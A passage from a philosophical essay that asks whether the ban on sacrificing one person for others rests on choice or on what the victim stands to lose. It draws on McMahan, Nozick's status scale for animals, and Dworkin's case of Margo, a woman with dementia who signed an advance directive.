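In his view, we ascribe a right to a group when we think that some treatment is normally good for each of its members, and so important that it would be wrong to withhold it from any of them, whatever others might gain. The will theory easily explains why adults can usually waive their rights, so he has to explain this too. He answers that freedom is itself good for adults, who are usually the best judges of their own interests, so a liberal society lets them decide whether to insist on the protection their rights give them. The power to waive a right is then an addition to the right, so the young man has the same right not to be killed as the baby, and also the authority to waive it.

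Hart could accept much of this and still keep the word "right" for duties that someone controls. Pomona College's *Hart on Rights* mentions that he later acknowledged some limits to his theory. But this reply doesn't help someone who wants to explain why sacrifice is wrong by appealing to choice alone. If the surgeon has a duty not to kill the baby that has nothing to do with the baby's choices, she presumably has the same duty to the young man, and would have had it even if he had been asleep when she wanted to ask him.

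### Babies who will choose later

Perhaps the surgeon should respect the choices the baby will make when he grows up. This is a good objection to some injuries, such as taking one of his kidneys, which he may resent when he is 30. But on this view it would be harder to object to taking his heart, because he would never grow up to resent it.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan accepts something like this about fetuses. In *The Ethics of Killing* (McMahan 2002) he describes a "morality of respect", which forbids sacrificing one individual's interests to protect the greater interests of others. He thinks it covers persons, meaning beings with fairly advanced psychological capacities, but not animals or fetuses. Killing a fetus therefore does not violate respect, but injuring one may, because the injury also harms the person the fetus becomes.

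McMahan doubts that the baby's potential to make choices already gives him the standing of someone who makes them. When McMahan wrote, Prince Charles had the potential to become king but did not yet have a king's rights. McMahan adds a case about dogs in *Infanticide*. Suppose we discovered that any dog could reach the mental level of a five-year-old child with intensive therapy every day for its first five years. Most people would not conclude that all dogs had been inviolable all along. They might regard only the dogs that had received the therapy as inviolable. The appeal to potential also leaves out babies with severe brain damage, who will never make the relevant choices. Yet killing the orphan for his organs would not seem any better if he were one of them.

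One could include these babies by saying that every human being is inviolable simply for being human. But some people make an exception for babies with anencephaly, who are born without most of the brain. A few parents have asked doctors to take such a baby's organs for transplant before it died, and courts have refused. In 1995 a committee of the American Medical Association recommended allowing it, and the association agreed at first but withdrew its support under pressure from religious groups. McMahan also imagines a series of animals that begins with an ordinary chimpanzee. Each has one more human gene than the last, until the final one has only human genes. It is hard to believe that at some point one extra gene, whatever it did to the animal's mind, would make it wrong to use the animal for transplants.

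McMahan ends up doubting that newborns are inviolable. *Beyond Infanticide* (Rodger, Blackshaw and Miller, 2018) quotes him admitting "significant misgivings and considerable unease" about the conclusion that doctors could use orphaned newborns to save other children, though he thinks his premises force him to accept it. Rodger and colleagues think this conclusion refutes any theory on which a serious right to life depends on advanced mental capacities. They note that Peter Singer, who defends infanticide in some cases, opposes taking babies' organs because it would damage our attitude of care and protection towards infants. Like Hare's reason for training surgeons never to kill, Singer's reason makes the baby's safety depend on how killing him would affect other people's habits.

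McMahan asks his students about a woman in the sixth month of pregnancy who could have an abortion so that surgeons could use the fetus's organs to save her three-year-old and three other children. Most say that she may not. But if he first asks about a woman who has an abortion at the same stage to spare herself moderate lifelong pain, most accept that abortion, and most then accept the one that saves four children. A fetus of that age could survive outside the womb, so it has much the same capacities as a premature baby. These are informal classroom results, and many people will think that pregnancy makes a great difference. Still, they suggest that some of our confidence about how to treat those who cannot choose depends on which case we consider first.

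### Nozick on animals

Nozick links constraints to the ability to shape one's life by a plan, which no newborn has. Yet he takes it for granted that children have claims. He imagines a couple who have reached a legal limit on births and propose to have one more child and eat it at age three. They argue that the child would otherwise never exist, and that three years of life are better than none. Nozick replies that once a person exists, he has claims even against those who created him in order to violate those claims. A three-year-old has hardly more of a life plan than a dog, so these claims must rest on something else, or on what the child will become.

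The example comes from a discussion of how we may treat animals. Nozick is sure that they count for something. If snapping your fingers in time to music would kill 10,000 contented cows, you should not do it, even if they would die painlessly. He then considers someone who enjoys swinging a baseball bat but can swing it only where a cow's head is in the way. The man takes no pleasure in killing the cow, but he would enjoy any other exercise less. Nozick asks why the extra pleasure of eating meat would justify killing cows if the extra pleasure of swinging the bat does not justify smashing the cow's skull. He concludes that, for Americans at least, it does not.

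He then states a position that many people seem to hold, "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, nobody may use or sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others, but people may sacrifice an animal whenever the benefits to other animals or people exceed its loss. Suppose a pig would lose 20 units of welfare if killed. We may kill it if doing so gives people 21 units that they could not get otherwise, but not if it gives them 19. The pig's welfare counts as much as the same amount of human welfare, but the pig has no further protection.

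Nozick calls this position "too minimal". If people always gained more from using animals than the animals lost, it would let us sacrifice almost all of them, just as utilitarianism would have us sacrifice everyone to a utility monster. It also seems to permit killing an animal painlessly if an equally happy one replaces it. Nozick also asks whether we could cause one person slight discomfort to save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering. The position forbids this, so it may protect people too strictly.

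Nozick introduced the experience machine as part of his argument about animals. If something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside, it may matter for animals too. He says we cannot claim that only animals' experiences limit what we may do to them until we know what this other thing is and have found that animals lack it.

Behind the slogan lies a ranking of beings, and Nozick distinguishes three statuses that a being might have.

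| Status | When may others sacrifice the being? |
|---|---|
| 1 | Never, for anyone's sake |
| 2 | Only for the sake of beings higher on the scale |
| 3 | For the sake of beings at the same level or higher |

On the usual view, animals have status 3 and we have status 1, though Nozick notes that some religious views allow God to sacrifice people for his own purposes. If we have status 2 instead, the visitors he imagined from another planet could be right to sacrifice us. We must then also ask whether one of us may sacrifice a neighbour for the visitors' benefit.

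It is not clear where a baby belongs on the scale. If a being's own abilities determine its place, a newborn ranks below an adult pig, and under the rule for animals the surgeon may operate, because five babies would gain 400 years of life in total and one would lose 80. In a footnote, Nozick raises a similar difficulty about two possible organisms with exactly the same present, past and future capacities, one a normal member of its species and the other an impaired member of a higher species. He asks whether it would be an anomaly to forbid treating them alike, but does not answer. Someone who wants to protect an impaired baby and not the pig has to say that forbidding it would not be an anomaly.

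### Margo

People with advanced dementia may have made choices about their present treatment while they still could. In *Life's Dominion*, Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik got to know as a medical student. She read mysteries but seemed to skip about in them at random, and she loved peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had met. Dworkin asks us to imagine that years earlier, when she was well, Margo had signed an advance directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. In Bae's version of the case, in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, she signed because a life with dementia would lack the self-awareness she thought essential to a worthwhile life.

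Suppose Margo now has pneumonia, and antibiotics would give her five more years as happy as this one. A hedonist would treat her. Someone who honours wishes has to decide whether her old refusal still counts.

Dworkin thinks it does, and he argues from both her autonomy and her welfare. We let people make their own decisions, including foolish ones, so that they can shape their lives according to their own convictions. Margo can no longer do this, so her directive, which she signed when she could still judge her life as a whole, has the authority of an autonomous choice that her present wishes lack. On welfare, Dworkin separates experiential interests, such as her enjoyment of sandwiches, from critical interests, which concern what would make her life a good one by her own standards. She thought that ending her life in dementia would spoil it, and she has not changed her mind, since she can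 no longer consider the question. So treating her would give her pleasant years but make her life worse overall. Dworkin allows that we might find it unforgivable to let such a happy woman die, but he thinks that treating her for this reason would still violate her autonomy.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that a patient's interests depend on the mental capacities she has now. Margo no longer cares how her life looks as a whole, so on Dresser's view she loses nothing if it fails to match her old ideals, but missing five happy years would be a real loss to her. People who sign directives also know little about what dementia will be like for them, and many imagine only misery.

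Dresser's view also has a drawback. If a lifelong vegetarian with dementia reaches for a sausage because the man beside her has one, her old conviction gives her nurses no reason to offer her something else, unless she would enjoy it just as much. Many families would feel that she had been let down. But eating a sausage matters far less than whether she lives, and one could think that her old values should guide her care without thinking that they should determine whether she lives.

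Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, rejects a premise in each of Dworkin's arguments. She denies that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests, and she questions his claim that they have lost the capacity for autonomy. On her account, a person can value something without having a view of her life as a whole. A retired teacher with dementia might not remember what year it is, yet think it important to comfort new patients on her ward and feel ashamed when she has been short with one of them. She has values as well as urges, and if she needs help to act on those values, her nurses can respect her by giving it, much as they might help someone who can't walk to get where she has decided to go.

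This seems right about the teacher, and it shows that the ability to choose can be partial. It leaves Margo's case open, because enjoying a sandwich is not the same as valuing something. Many patients eventually lose even the ability to value, and we would still have to decide what respect requires then.

Doctors tend to follow what patients with dementia want now, while most philosophers have given decisive weight to the advance directives those patients wrote earlier. Walsh, in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, disagrees with the philosophers. She draws on L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, one that changes what a person cares about in ways she could not have foreseen. Persad (2020), in *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience*, replies that even if dementia is such an experience, we would still have our reasons to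 honour many directives. Becoming a parent may transform people too, and we still hold them to contracts they signed before.

In a 2020 experiment, Brian Earp, Stephen Latham and Kevin Tobia tested how ordinary people judge such conflicts. Participants who thought the patient was still her "true self", the person she really was deep down, favoured what she wanted now over her earlier instructions. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Advanced Care & Aging* (2022) reports a larger follow-up study, also led by Earp, and a small earlier study. In the earlier study, people thought about their legal right to make decisions mainly in terms of whether they would still be themselves, and less in terms of how well their minds would work.

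This result is the opposite of what one might have expected. If Margo is still the woman who signed the directive, the directive is her own decision about her own life. If she has become someone else, it is one person's order that another should die, and Nozick's ban on sacrifice would seem to apply. The participants apparently reasoned that if she is still herself, what she wants now is what she really wants. Some may also have wanted her to live and called her her true self for that reason. Either way, the results show whose wishes people defer to but do not settle whether they are right to do so.

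### Margo's organs

Suppose that Margo's directive, instead of refusing treatment, had said that if she ever had advanced dementia, surgeons should kill her and use her organs to save five strangers. She wrote it when she was well, and she now has advanced dementia. She is eating a sandwich when the surgeon comes in with a syringe. She looks frightened and pulls her arm away.

On Dworkin's account of autonomy, the surgeon would honour Margo's choice by killing her, since her fright is not an autonomous decision. Ivo, who signed a similar agreement with his friends, could at least say that he had changed his mind, but Margo does not know there is anything to change her mind about. Yet it is hard to believe that the surgeon may kill her. The orphan who never signed anything is safe from the surgeon, and it would be strange if Margo had less protection than he does because she was once able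 to sign.

We take Margo's fear seriously because she is enjoying her life and will lose it. The same loss explains why the surgeon must not kill the orphan, who is too young even to fear her. Someone who rests the ban on wishes alone could reply that Margo refuses by pulling her arm away. But a dog that pulls its paw away from the vet refuses in the same sense, and few people think this settles what the vet may do.

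So wishes alone cannot support a ban that protects everyone we want to protect. They can still be decisive for people able to choose, as in Sleeper and Volunteer. A ban that also covers babies and people like Margo has to depend partly on what they stand to lose. But each of the five sick babies stands to lose as much as the orphan, so his loss cannot by itself explain why the surgeon must spare him and let them die.
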